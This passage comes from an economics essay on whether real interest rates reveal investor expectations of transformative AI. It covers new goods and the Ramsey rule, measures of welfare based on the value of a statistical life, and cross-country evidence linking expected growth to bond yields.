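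| Almost nothing | +0.7 points | +2.3 points | +7.7 points |
| Half | +0.4 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| The same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half as much again | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.2 |

The second row is a larger concession to the objection than it may look, because it assumes that the product range grows almost as fast as spending. If new goods instead kept the 75% share of growth from the earlier example, 30 years of growth at 30% would still leave a dollar worth only about 1% of what it is worth now, and the change in yield would be very close to that in the top row.

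These calculations suggest that investors' uncertainty about whether a transformation will happen limits what we can learn from bonds more than new goods do. Interest rates often move by three-quarters of a percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI, so even without new goods, low rates would be weak evidence that investors had ruled out a transformation. Low rates are much stronger evidence that investors don't think one is nearly certain.

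Money would be worthless after human extinction, and Andrews and Farboodi (2026) note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a future payment might also have no value in a post-scarcity economy, where people could consume without limit. New goods make a post-scarcity economy less likely, because there would still be something worth buying, but they don't reduce the risk of extinction. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years would add the same three-quarters of a percentage point to the yield with or without new goods.

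### Envy, habits and short-sightedness

Trammell compares new goods with the desire to keep up with other people, which could also keep a dollar valuable as people get richer. Someone whose income suddenly tripled today might hardly know what to do with the extra money, but if everyone's income triples over several decades, the same person may still want more to compete with the neighbours.

Habits can have a similar effect. A family that flies abroad every summer may come to see the trip as a necessity, and value the money for the flights as much as it once valued the money for a camping trip. The effect on interest rates depends on whose spending, past or present, people compare their own with. Chow and colleagues report that faster growth still raises the real rate when people get used to their own consumption, but that it would have no effect in the extreme case where people care only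 about the difference between their consumption and the average.

Anything short of that extreme may change the result a good deal. Suppose people care about how much they consume above 90% of the average. Someone who consumes the average of 100 is 10 above that standard. If everyone's consumption doubles, the standard rises from 90 to 180, and that person is 20 above it. The margin they care about has doubled, so their marginal utility falls as far as it would have if they didn't compare their consumption with other people's.

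In other models, envy cancels a fixed share of the fall in marginal utility, so it affects interest rates exactly as new goods would if they made up that share of growth. If envy cancelled three-quarters of the fall, past growth of 2% would be consistent with a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% would raise the rate to 16%.

Envy, habits and new goods could all explain why people have saved more than the ordinary Ramsey rule predicts, and the more envy and habits explain, the less is left for new goods to explain. But they have different implications for welfare. If people care only about their rank, a boom that makes everyone ten times richer leaves nobody better off, whereas a boom in Trammell's new goods could make everyone far better off. We could not tell from a low interest rate which kind of boom investors expected. It is easier to see how AI could speed up the arrival of new goods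 than how it could make people more envious, so only the new-goods argument offers a clear reason to expect the future to differ from the past.

Chow and colleagues point out that interest rates would reflect a coming boom even if households were completely short-sighted, as long as financial markets looked ahead. Rates would not reflect the boom if nobody in the economy saw it coming.

The 2023 draft discussed these cases in its main theoretical section. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that the June 2026 version, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, still concludes that either rapid growth or the risk of extinction would raise long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version's appendix lists growing product variety, some kinds of habit and short-sighted consumers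 as exceptions, and cites both Scanlon and Trammell on variety. In these models, people could expect AI to speed up growth while real yields stayed flat or fell. The 2023 draft said only that new goods could leave the rate unaffected.

### Whether people would need to save for new goods

Trammell does not think new goods defeat the argument. His best guess is that they have considerably slowed the fall in marginal utility as people have grown richer, but have not reversed it. He expects the same in an AI boom, and thinks most investors who saw one coming would expect extra money to be worth less to them. He still sees low interest rates as evidence that most investors don't expect such a boom soon, although the rates cannot show exactly what investors believe.

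A numerical example illustrates Halperin's reply that people will be rich enough anyway. Suppose a treatment that adds 20 years to life will become available in 20 years and cost $500,000 at today's prices. Someone who earns $60,000 a year now, and whose income grows with the economy at 30% a year, will then earn about $11 million a year. The treatment will cost them a little over two weeks' pay, so they don't need to save for it now.

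The reply assumes that people's incomes keep up with the economy. A translator who expects AI to take her job, or a pensioner on a fixed income, might have good reason to save for the same treatment. Unequal gains could therefore hold interest rates down even if new goods alone would not.

Life extension could support the objection in another way if people could buy unlimited amounts of it. Suppose extra years of healthy life were available at a fixed price of $100,000 each. A household that already lived comfortably might spend every further dollar on more time. Its hundredth million would buy ten years, just as its first did, so an extra dollar would be worth as much to the household however rich it became.

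Three things would have to be true for this to work. The second extra century of life would have to cost little more than the first. People would also have to care about years in the distant future. At a time preference of 1%, a year of life that begins a century later is worth only about 37% as much today. Finally, the price of treatments could not fall far. If AI made them as cheap as aspirin, people would soon have all the years that medicine could give them and would go back to spending their last dollar on something else.

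A shortage of treatments would not necessarily encourage people to lend at low rates either. If clinics could treat only a fixed number of patients, richer patients would bid up the price of treatment. Suppose incomes and that price both rose by 30% a year. Savings that earned 2% would cover a smaller share of the price every year, so anyone saving for treatment would look for an investment that kept up with it.

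### What borrowers would pay

Even if new goods made everyone eager to save, interest rates would also depend on how much businesses wanted to borrow. Cowen predicted in a newspaper column that AI would raise real interest rates for several decades because it would require enormous investment in chips, computing and energy, and would make other projects worth funding. If AI made it cheap to remove salt from seawater, for example, developers might want to build across dry parts of California, Arizona and Nevada. He thought artificial general intelligence could plausibly raise investment by 5% or more of American GDP. He expected rates to fall again once AI had created enough wealth to replenish savings.

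Some of this borrowing has already begun. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin cited Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion to build data centres, and said such demand was probably already pushing interest rates up. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that data-centre investment is pushing rates up, but that lower housing investment is offsetting the effect for now. Andrews and Farboodi add that good news about future productivity can even reduce investment for a while, if firms delay projects they could not later undo.

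Central bankers disagree about AI's overall effect on interest rates. As Christensen and Rudebusch recount, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr argued in a 2026 speech that AI would raise the demand for capital and might also lead households to save less, because they would expect higher wages. He had already modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real interest rate. Stephen Miran, a former governor, and Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, have argued that AI will lower production costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower for some time. Their argument does not depend on whether new goods make people want to save.

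The demand for capital creates a more basic problem for the new-goods objection. Suppose AI makes it possible to invest a dollar in machines and have $1.30 worth of machines a year later, however many machines people build. Nobody would then lend at 2%, because they could earn 30% by buying machines. The interest rate would be about 30%, whatever people planned to do with their money.

The modified Ramsey rule would still hold in this economy, but it would determine growth instead of the interest rate. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, an interest rate of 30% requires spending per product to grow by 14.5% a year. Total spending would grow at the same rate without new goods, but at 29.5% a year if the product range grew by 15% a year. The prospect of new goods would make people save more, which fits Trammell's conclusion that a society expecting such goods should save much more than would be optimal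 in standard models. The extra savings would pay for more machines, and the economy would grow faster without any fall in the interest rate.

Long-term rates would rise before the machines arrived, because a 30-year yield is roughly an average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the period. If investors expected 15 years at 2% followed by 15 years at 30%, the yield today would be about 15%.

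The new-goods objection therefore holds only if the return on investment falls as people save more. This could happen if machines required an input that was scarce and hard to produce, such as land or energy. Each new machine would then earn less than the last, and eager savers could push the return down towards the rate they would accept. Economists who expect such shortages to slow growth have a better case for predicting low interest rates than those who expect machines to multiply without limit.

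Competition for wealth could also raise interest rates, even if marginal utility never fell. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca assumes that households will receive the income from automated work in proportion to the wealth they hold when transformative AI arrives. Households would then value capital for its share of that future income as well as for what it earns now, so they would lend only at a high return. In his main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

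The return on machines can also diverge from the interest rate on government bonds, because machines are a riskier investment. In a later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI affects some households differently from others. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

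## Measuring welfare by what people pay to avoid death

Economists can also estimate how much better life has become without counting goods, from how much money people want in return for accepting a small risk of dying. People should ask for more if they enjoy their lives more or expect to live longer. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones turned this idea into a measure of welfare.

Economists express such choices as the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Faster, Please! gives the example of workers who want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. If 10,000 people take such jobs, employers pay an extra $10 million and one more worker dies on average, so the VSL is $10 million. This is the total that many workers accept for a small risk each, not the amount one person would accept to die. Governments use the VSL to decide which safety measures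 are worth their cost. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for 2025, so a crash barrier that should save one life is worth building if it costs less than that.

To find the wage premium for danger, economists must separate it from everything else that affects pay. Costa and Kahn (2002), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, combined five American censuses with official death rates for each industry. They compared full-time male workers of similar age, schooling and background, and estimated how much more men earned in industries with higher death rates. If an industry has one more death per million hours worked and pays $1 an hour more, employers pay an extra $1 million for each extra death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $1 million.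 Costa and Kahn estimated a VSL of roughly $1 million for 1940 and between $4 million and $5 million for 1980, both in 1990 dollars.

### From the price of risk to lifetime utility

Suppose a woman expects the rest of her life to bring her 1,000 units of well-being, and an extra dollar today would bring her 0.0001 units. A one-in-10,000 risk of death costs her 0.1 units on average. Because $1,000 also brings her 0.1 units, she would just be willing to take the risk for that sum. Her VSL is therefore $10 million, which is 1,000 divided by 0.0001. In general:

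VSL = W / u′

The value of a statistical life (VSL) equals W/u′, where W is remaining lifetime utility and u′ is the marginal utility of spending. W is the well-being a person expects from the rest of life, with later years discounted for time preference. It is measured relative to death, so a life with a W of zero would be no better than being dead. Rearranging the equation gives W = VSL × u′, so anyone who knew the VSL and u′ could calculate W.

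Nobody can observe marginal utility directly, but by the reasoning behind the Ramsey rule, interest rates show how fast savers expect it to change. If the interest rate, i, is 5% and ρ is 1%, a dollar next year must be worth about 4% less to them than a dollar today. Marginal utility therefore grows at ρ − i, which is usually negative. Since W is the VSL multiplied by marginal utility, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

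growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

Savers might also die before they can spend their money, which should make saving less attractive. Trammell and Jones remove this complication by assuming that people can buy fair annuities, which pay exactly enough extra interest during life to compensate for the risk of dying, in return for any savings left at death. Without annuities, their estimate of utility growth would be about one percentage point a year higher.

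The formula needs no price index, because the VSL and the interest rate can both stay in ordinary dollars. Suppose the VSL grows by 6% a year, the interest rate is 5% and ρ is 1%, so lifetime utility grows by 2%. If statisticians put inflation at 3%, the real VSL grows by 3%, the real interest rate is 2%, and lifetime utility still grows by 2%. If they mistakenly put inflation at 1%, both real figures are two percentage points higher and the error cancels out.

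Measuring welfare this way avoids the errors in claim A, that statistics miss gains from new and better products. It also avoids the problem in claim B, because nobody has to express modern life as a multiple of the basket of goods from 1940. If antibiotics, cleaner air or political freedom make people value their lives more, the VSL should reflect that, whether or not anyone sells those things. The formula doesn't require an estimate of θ or of how fast the product range grows, since the interest rate already reflects anything that keeps a dollar valuable.

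### American lives since 1940

Trammell and Jones apply the formula to the United States with ρ set to 1%. For the interest rate, they use the three-month Treasury bill rate plus one percentage point. The extra point is meant to offset the lower return investors accept because the bills are almost as convenient as cash.

One of Trammell and Jones's two VSL series joins Costa and Kahn's estimates for 1940 to 1980 to the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. The slides they presented in March 2026, marked preliminary, break the result down by period. The figures in the breakdown are percentages per year, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

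| Period | VSL growth | Interest rate | Growth of marginal utility | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | −4.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | −3.7 | 2.3 |

At a growth rate of 2.3% a year, lifetime utility is about 6.9 times as high in 2024 as in 1940. The second series assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, and gives a 5.1-fold increase. The final paper, published later in 2026, reports a rise of more than fivefold.

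The conventional method gives much smaller gains. Economists choose a fixed formula for how well-being depends on consumption, then put real consumption per person into it. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell uses the logarithm of annual consumption in thousands of dollars, which treats $1,000 a year as just enough to make life worth living. Someone whose consumption rises from $10,000 to $40,000 becomes 1.6 times as well off. By this method, the average American's annual well-being rose 1.9-fold between 1940 and 2024. Allowing for longer lives raises the figure to 2.4. Trammell and Jones suggest the gap between the two methods comes from new and better goods, which raise the limit on how good life can be.

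The breakdown by period gives reason to be careful, though. About 90% of the total gain comes from the 1940s and the 1960s. According to the table, life became 2.7 times as valuable during the 1940s, improved by only 12% in the 1950s and then more than doubled in the 1960s. This pattern is hard to explain by anything in American life, and error in the VSL estimates is a more likely cause. In Costa and Kahn's preferred sample, the wage premium for 1960 is the only one that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the 1960 estimate is too low, the 1950s look worse than they were and the 1960s look better.

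The fall after 1980 is also suspicious, because personal computers, the internet and effective treatment for HIV all arrived in those years. It could be real, but the calculation compares two different kinds of VSL. The 1980 figure comes from the wages of men under 46, while the 2024 figure is an official value for everyone. The Department of Transportation set its method in 2013 and has since adjusted the value by formula for prices and incomes, without measuring wage premiums again. If the true 2024 figure were about $17 million instead of $13.7 million, the fall would disappear. Trammell had worried that adding current government figures to the older series might not teach us much.

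The series tied to income rises slightly over the same period, from 4.2 times the 1940 level in 1980 to 5.1 times in 2024. In between, it falls to 3.2 times in 2000, after two decades of high interest rates.

### How sensitive the result is

Raising or lowering VSL growth, time preference or the interest rate by one percentage point changes estimated utility growth by one point a year. Over 84 years, that multiplies or divides the total gain by about 2.3. The table shows lifetime utility in 2024 as a multiple of its 1940 level for different interest rates. For the wage-based series, the slides stop at two points above the Treasury-bill rate. The last two figures in that column extend the slides' calculation with the same formula.

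| Interest rate | VSL based on wages | VSL in proportion to income |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury-bill rate | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (baseline) | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A rate only two points above the Treasury-bill rate brings the result close to the conventional estimate. The final paper reports that with a rate four points above it, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940, which matches the income-based series.

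Households face different interest rates, so it is not obvious which one to use. A family paying 20% on a credit card must value a dollar today far more than a dollar next year, while a retired couple may earn almost nothing on its savings. We can infer little about marginal utility from households that neither save nor borrow. The Treasury-bill rate was an especially poor guide to household choices in the 1940s, when the Federal Reserve held it below half a percent for several years while prices rose by about 5% a year. As one check, Trammell's essay leaves out that decade, partly because young men in 1940 may have expected to die in a war, and still finds that lifetime utility more than tripled between 1950 and 1980.

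The rate of time preference, ρ, is equally uncertain, and we can't infer it from a market price. The baseline gain of 6.9 falls to 3.0 if ρ is zero and rises to about 16 if ρ is 2%.

Risk may be the hardest problem. Fear of disasters can keep interest rates low even when people expect to grow richer. If the disasters never happened, marginal utility fell faster than interest rates imply, and the formula overstates the gain. Trammell thinks this may be part of the explanation but doubts it can be all of it. When he replaced Treasury bills with an imaginary safe investment that doubled savers' money every decade, and set ρ to zero, lifetime utility still rose by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% by the conventional method.

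Large swings in marginal utility would distort estimates of utility growth even without a run of good luck. Suppose each year a dollar is equally likely to become 50% more or 50% less valuable to savers. On average its value does not change, so the interest rate would equal ρ. But after one rise and one fall, the dollar is worth 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of what it was. Over many years its value would usually fall a long way, while the interest rate would still equal ρ. Financial economists often infer very large swings in marginal utility from the high average return on shares. According to the March slides, swings of that size can make estimated utility growth negative, and work on the problem is unfinished.

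### Whether wages reveal the value of life

The statistician Andrew Gelman, following the economist Peter Dorman, argues in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for greater risk of death. Commenters on his post disagreed. One quoted the journal of William Brewer, who visited the New Idria mercury mines in California in the 1860s. Men there could earn $20 a day cleaning poisonous condensers, and three or four days of the work permanently ruined many workers' health.

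Replying to several of the comments, Dorman said he would not be surprised to find a premium in Alaskan fishing, where the dangers are well known and capable deckhands are probably scarce. But he thought the study of that industry had failed to separate the risk of death from the misery of working in foul weather. He also expected premiums to vary enormously between jobs, and noted that many people in dangerous work deny the danger to themselves. Such workers may accept a risk for much less than their lives are worth to them.

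Labour economists have similar concerns. The usual method assumes that workers can easily move between employers, so a firm with worse conditions has to pay more. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) reviews evidence that jobs with better conditions tend to have higher pay too, and concludes that wage comparisons have generally not given reliable estimates of what workers will pay for better conditions. If the best employers offer both high pay and safety, a comparison across firms will understate what workers would pay for safety, and may even suggest that they would pay nothing. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) also finds that credibility problems persist, but describes newer methods that address some of them by using records of individual workers and employers, or changes in working conditions that are close to random.

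These objections matter less for a growth rate than for a level. If every VSL estimate since 1940 were half the true figure, the estimated growth would still be right. Errors that change over time do distort growth. Costa and Kahn argue that such errors made them underestimate the rise. For example, they could not separate deaths from non-fatal injuries, which probably inflated their earlier estimates more because injuries were more common then. But if only the 1940 estimate were half the true figure, the 6.9-fold gain would shrink to about 3.5-fold.

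Costa and Kahn found that the VSL rose by 1.5% to 1.7% for each 1% rise in income per person, but other evidence suggests slower growth. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated a rise of 0.5% to 0.6%. If real incomes grow by 2% a year, using 0.55% instead of the 1% in the income-based series lowers annual VSL growth by 0.9 percentage points. That cuts the 5.1-fold gain to about 2.4-fold, the same as the conventional estimate with longer lives included. Trammell tried 0.5% for 1940 to 1980 and found that a gap remained, but he used the Treasury-bill rate without adding a percentage point.

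A rising VSL may also mean that people have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are, such as a loss of belief in heaven or a stronger sense of duty to stay alive for others. *The rising premium of life part 2*, an essay on LessWrong, reports weak evidence that people in middle-income countries today value life more than people in rich countries did at the same income. New goods would explain this, since the same income now buys antibiotics and mobile phones, but so would a change in attitudes. Trammell treats his result as slight evidence for several explanations, including faster growth in utility, slower growth in the VSL and greater fear of death.

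The case for a fivefold gain is therefore weak, and Trammell and Jones call their own calculation "just suggestive". The formula is better supported than the estimate, and it shows what economists miss when they try to infer expectations from interest rates alone.

### What an interest rate cannot reveal

A product can make people much better off without giving them a reason to save, as the free AI tutor did in the earlier example. Trammell points out more generally that saving shows only how marginal utility changes, and attitudes to financial risk show only how quickly it falls as spending rises at a given time. Neither shows how much utility itself has grown.

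Suppose the interest rate is 3% and ρ is 1% in two countries, so marginal utility falls by 2% a year in both. If the VSL grows by 2% a year in the first country, lifetime utility there does not grow. If the VSL grows by 12% a year in the second, lifetime utility there grows by 10% a year. Since the interest rate is the same in both countries, low rates alone cannot show that people expect little improvement in their lives. They are still evidence that savers do not expect the marginal utility of a dollar to fall quickly. For any given growth in the VSL, a lower interest rate implies faster growth in lifetime utility.

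The VSL covers the whole of a person's remaining life, so it already includes any hopes and fears people have about AI, but it combines them in one number. Take someone who expects 40 more years of equally good life and has a ρ of 1%. If she became convinced that AI would give her 80 such years, her remaining lifetime utility would rise by about two-thirds, and so would her VSL if an extra dollar today were still worth the same to her. If she instead came to believe there was a 20% chance of AI killing everyone in 20 years, her VSL would fall by about 9%. A steady VSL could therefore mean that people expect nothing unusual or that their hopes and fears roughly cancel out.

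A transformation also might not raise the value of a statistical life. Trammell notes that new goods could increase the value of an extra dollar proportionally more than they increase utility. People would then be better off but less willing to give up money for safety.

To learn how much improvement people expect, we would need a forecast of the VSL as well as an interest rate. Suppose investors could trade a contract that paid out according to the VSL in 2055, and its price implied a VSL of $100 million, compared with $14.2 million in 2025. The VSL would then be growing by about 6.5% a year. With a 30-year interest rate of 5% and ρ at 1%, and leaving risk aside, investors would be expecting lifetime utility to grow by 2.5% a year and roughly double by 2055. No such market exists, and the official American VSL is no substitute, because it is calculated from past prices and incomes and won't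 reflect news about AI until that news has changed them.

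## The historical record of growth and interest rates

Halperin first replied to the new-goods objection with historical evidence. New goods have arrived throughout modern history, and if they had fully preserved the value of an extra dollar, fast growth would not have coincided with higher real interest rates. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that the two had coincided, citing data from his work with Chow and Mazlish on 60 countries over several decades. Other economists have looked for the same pattern and often failed to find it.

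### Growth forecasts and bond yields

Interest rates depend on expected growth, which may differ from actual growth. Chow and colleagues therefore used forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly surveys professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. The 2023 draft of their paper covers 89 countries.

For 14 countries, they measured ten-year real interest rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the larger group, they subtracted the inflation that forecasters expected from the yields on ordinary bonds.

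Part of a risky government's yield compensates lenders for the chance that it won't repay them. To remove it, the economists used the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. Suppose the insurance costs 1% of the loan each year. If lenders would recover 60% of their money after a default, as the economists assumed in their draft, this price implies a 22% chance of default within ten years, or about 2.5% a year. They subtracted this annual probability from the yield. That seems too much, because lenders would lose only 40% of their money in a default, so an extra 1% a year would cover the expected loss. However, Chow and his co-authors report that subtracting the insurance price itself also gave significant results in the same direction.

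The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose, on average, for each extra point of expected growth. Standard errors are in brackets. If the method is sound, the true slope probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| What the regression compares | Linked bonds, GDP | Linked bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
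| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

All 16 slopes are positive, and 15 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions on changes more, because these cancel out any error that affects a country's real rate equally in every survey. The slopes in those three rows average 0.53, so an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about half a point higher.

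In the Ramsey rule without new goods, this slope is θ. An average of 0.53 would put θ below 1, and in Decker's argument better quality lowers interest rates only if θ is below 1. But Halperin said in the 2025 interview that the paper's estimates pointed to a θ above 1, so later versions may have found steeper slopes.

In the regressions on changes, growth forecasts explain only 1% to 10% of the movement in real rates. The regressions also do not include country or year fixed effects, so if ageing populations reduced both expected growth and real rates in many countries at once, the slope could be positive even if growth had no effect on rates.

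Chow and his co-authors also dropped observations in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or the real rate by more than three points. Including these observations left every slope positive and most significant. But the main estimates leave out the largest revisions to expected growth, which are the closest thing in the data to news of a transformation.

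A second test compares real rates with the growth that followed. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Based on the fitted line for ten-year bonds, the American real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implies a forecast of 2.6% annual growth, and the British rate of −0.2% implies 0.7%. According to the draft, this takes the data "far too seriously". The American bond data begin in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so there are only four 20-year periods for the United States, all of which include the years from 2003 to 2019.

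The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the 2026 version still finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth.

### Why other studies find a weaker link

Hamilton and colleagues (2016) used long American records and data from OECD countries since 1970. They averaged real rates and growth over several years to estimate the trend in each, and found some evidence that the two rose together, but the result depended on which countries and years they included. Andrews and Farboodi list this study with others by Lunsford and West, Borio and co-authors, and Rogoff and co-authors, which together found a modest or even negative link. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of loan length and of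 the measure of expected inflation.

Over short periods, high interest rates reduce growth. Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate from 2% to 6% to fight inflation. Businesses adjust prices and wages slowly, so the real rate rises, people spend less and growth falls. Data on short-term rates will then show high real rates alongside low growth, even if faster long-run growth would raise real rates. Chow and colleagues use ten-year rates to avoid this problem.

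The measure of inflation matters because lenders care about future inflation, which many historical studies estimate from past inflation. In September 2023, American prices were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, but professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7% over the next year. Projecting past inflation forward would have put the real rate one percentage point too low.

If such errors were random, they would make the estimated slope less precise without pushing it up or down. But they may follow the business cycle. Suppose inflation is 5% in a boom, lenders expect it to average 2% over the next decade, and a ten-year bond yields 6%. The true real rate is 4%, but subtracting current inflation gives 1%. In a slump, inflation is zero, lenders still expect 2%, and the bond yields 3%. The true real rate is 1%, but subtracting current inflation gives 3%. The backward-looking measure therefore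 makes the real rate look lower in the boom than in the slump, when it is actually higher.

*Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, an earlier version of Lunsford and West's study, found that American real rates tended to be higher when total hours worked were growing faster, and lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, a group that tends to save. An economy can grow because more people are working or because each worker produces more, but only higher output per worker makes the average person richer. The link with hours worked is therefore weak evidence on whether richer people value a dollar less. Chow and colleagues use forecasts of total GDP and consumption, which combine both sources of growth.

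Central banks may influence long-term rates too. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, argues that people who have lived through high inflation keep expecting it, so a central bank must keep real rates high for years to bring their expectations down. In his model, people do not foresee the eventual fall in short-term rates, so long-term real rates rise about as much as short-term ones. Real rates could then drift for decades without any change in expected growth.

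Christensen and Rudebusch report a pattern that also suggests real yields are closely tied to the central bank. Between 1997 and 2019, nearly all of the fall in the ten-year US real yield happened within three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings. Investors may have been learning about long-run growth from the Fed, but it would be odd for them to learn so little on other days. The pattern broke down after 2020.

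Explanations of the recent fall in real rates give growth a substantial role. In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith judged that world growth might slow by up to one percentage point over a decade, and that expecting this slowdown could explain about one point of the fall. They attributed another 0.9 points to demographic changes that encouraged saving. Their growth estimates imply a one-point change in the interest rate for each point of growth, about twice the average slope in the 2023 draft.

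Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, used Consensus Economics forecasts to estimate that changes in expected growth and uncertainty account for about 65% of the fall in American real rates since 1990. They call the remaining 35% pure discounting. If people expected more new goods without expecting faster growth, the effect on interest rates would be part of that 35%, mixed in with the effects of greater patience and money arriving from abroad.

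Ten-year yields and explicit forecasts are better evidence of what bond investors expect than short-term rates and past inflation. I would therefore give more weight to the positive slopes than to the weak or negative ones.

But they cover only about 30 years, which is too short to separate the effects of expected growth from those of a few slow swings in monetary policy and population.

### Seven centuries of falling rates

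The historian Paul Schmelzing used archives to reconstruct real interest rates back to the fourteenth century and found that they had fallen by roughly 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points a century. The decline continued through the industrial revolution, even as annual growth rose from about 0.3% to 3% over that transition, by Halperin's rough figures. The new-goods objection might lead us to expect falling rates, because the same transition brought railways, electric light and antibiotics.

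But the predicted rise in rates was small. Although growth increased tenfold, it rose by only 2.7 percentage points. With a slope of 0.53, that would raise the real rate by about 1.4 points, spread over a century or more. A downward trend in rates of about a point a century could hide most of that rise. Lenders in 1780 also had little reason to foresee the coming growth, and bond prices cannot reflect growth that nobody expects.

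Safer lending may explain much of the trend. If a king has a 4% chance each year of repaying nothing, a lender who charges 6% earns about 2% on average. As governments became more reliable, the rates they paid could fall without any change in the return lenders expected. Chow and colleagues note that Schmelzing's real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared default. His series also relies on expected inflation estimated from past inflation.

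Other economists think people became more patient, perhaps because patient families left more descendants. That would lower ρ, the rate of time preference, and reduce interest rates at any given rate of growth. Cowen gives the conventional view that rates fall as societies get richer because lending becomes safer and people have more wealth to save. New goods could also have lowered rates, but the long series can't be used to separate their effect from those of the other causes.

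### What the slopes can say about new goods

In the Ramsey rule with new goods, interest rates depend on growth minus the growth of the product range. Let s be the share of any extra growth that comes from a wider range of products. The slope that economists estimate is then:

slope = θ × (1 − s)

A slope of 0.53 could mean that θ is 0.53 and new goods had no effect, that θ is 2 and new goods supplied 74% of the extra growth, or that θ is 5 and they supplied 89%. The regressions cannot distinguish these cases. A positive slope does show that new goods have not fully offset the effect of growth on the value of a dollar, which supports Halperin against the view that they always do.

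Much of the variation in growth comes from countries that are catching up with richer ones, mostly by adopting products that already exist elsewhere. Suppose the product range expands by 1.5% a year everywhere, θ is 2 and ρ is 1%. A rich country growing at 2% will have a real interest rate of 2%, and a poorer one growing at 6% will have a rate of 10%. The slope between them is 2, the same as θ, so an economist comparing them would conclude that new goods had no effect, even though new goods account for three-quarters of growth in the rich country. If AI then raised growth there mainly by creating new products, interest rates would rise much less than that slope implies.

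Some products reach poorer countries only as those countries grow, so the actual data probably fall between this example and one in which new goods keep pace with growth.

Patents would provide a better test. The 2023 draft proposes using them as a source of changes in expected growth that interest rates did not cause. Many patents protect new products, so a rise in real rates after a wave of valuable patents would be much stronger evidence against the objection than a rise in a country building more roads and houses. The draft's introduction reports a clear link, but its section on patents contains only the words "In progress". The December 2024 abstract mentions only the cross-country data.

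The same draft cites a case in which a new good, an AIDS therapy in Malawi, did make people save more. When the therapy became available, life expectancy rose and people also spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Chow and colleagues use these studies to argue that a greater risk of death reduces saving, but the studies also support the idea that life-extending medicine could increase it. Neither study shows what would happen to interest rates if everyone's income were also growing by 30% a year.

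### Extending the line to 30% growth

Suppose expected growth rose from 2% to 30%, starting from a real interest rate of 2%. With the lowest slope in the table, 0.19, the rate would rise to about 7%. With the average slope, 0.53, it would rise to 17%, and with the highest, 0.99, to 30%. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the 2.75% that Halperin gave for the American 30-year real rate in the Mercatus Center interview. The middle figure is close to the 16% calculated earlier, and both assume that new goods keep their past share of growth.

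If θ were 2 and new goods supplied 95% of the extra growth, the slope would fall to 0.1 and the real rate would reach only about 5%. The regressions don't rule this out, because no country in the sample has had an economy like that.

The record also has no examples of growth near 30% a year. Halperin's example of an extraordinary boom is China, which grew by about 10% a year for three decades. A straight line fitted mostly to countries that grew more slowly may not hold at three times China's rate, even if the mix of new and old goods stays the same.

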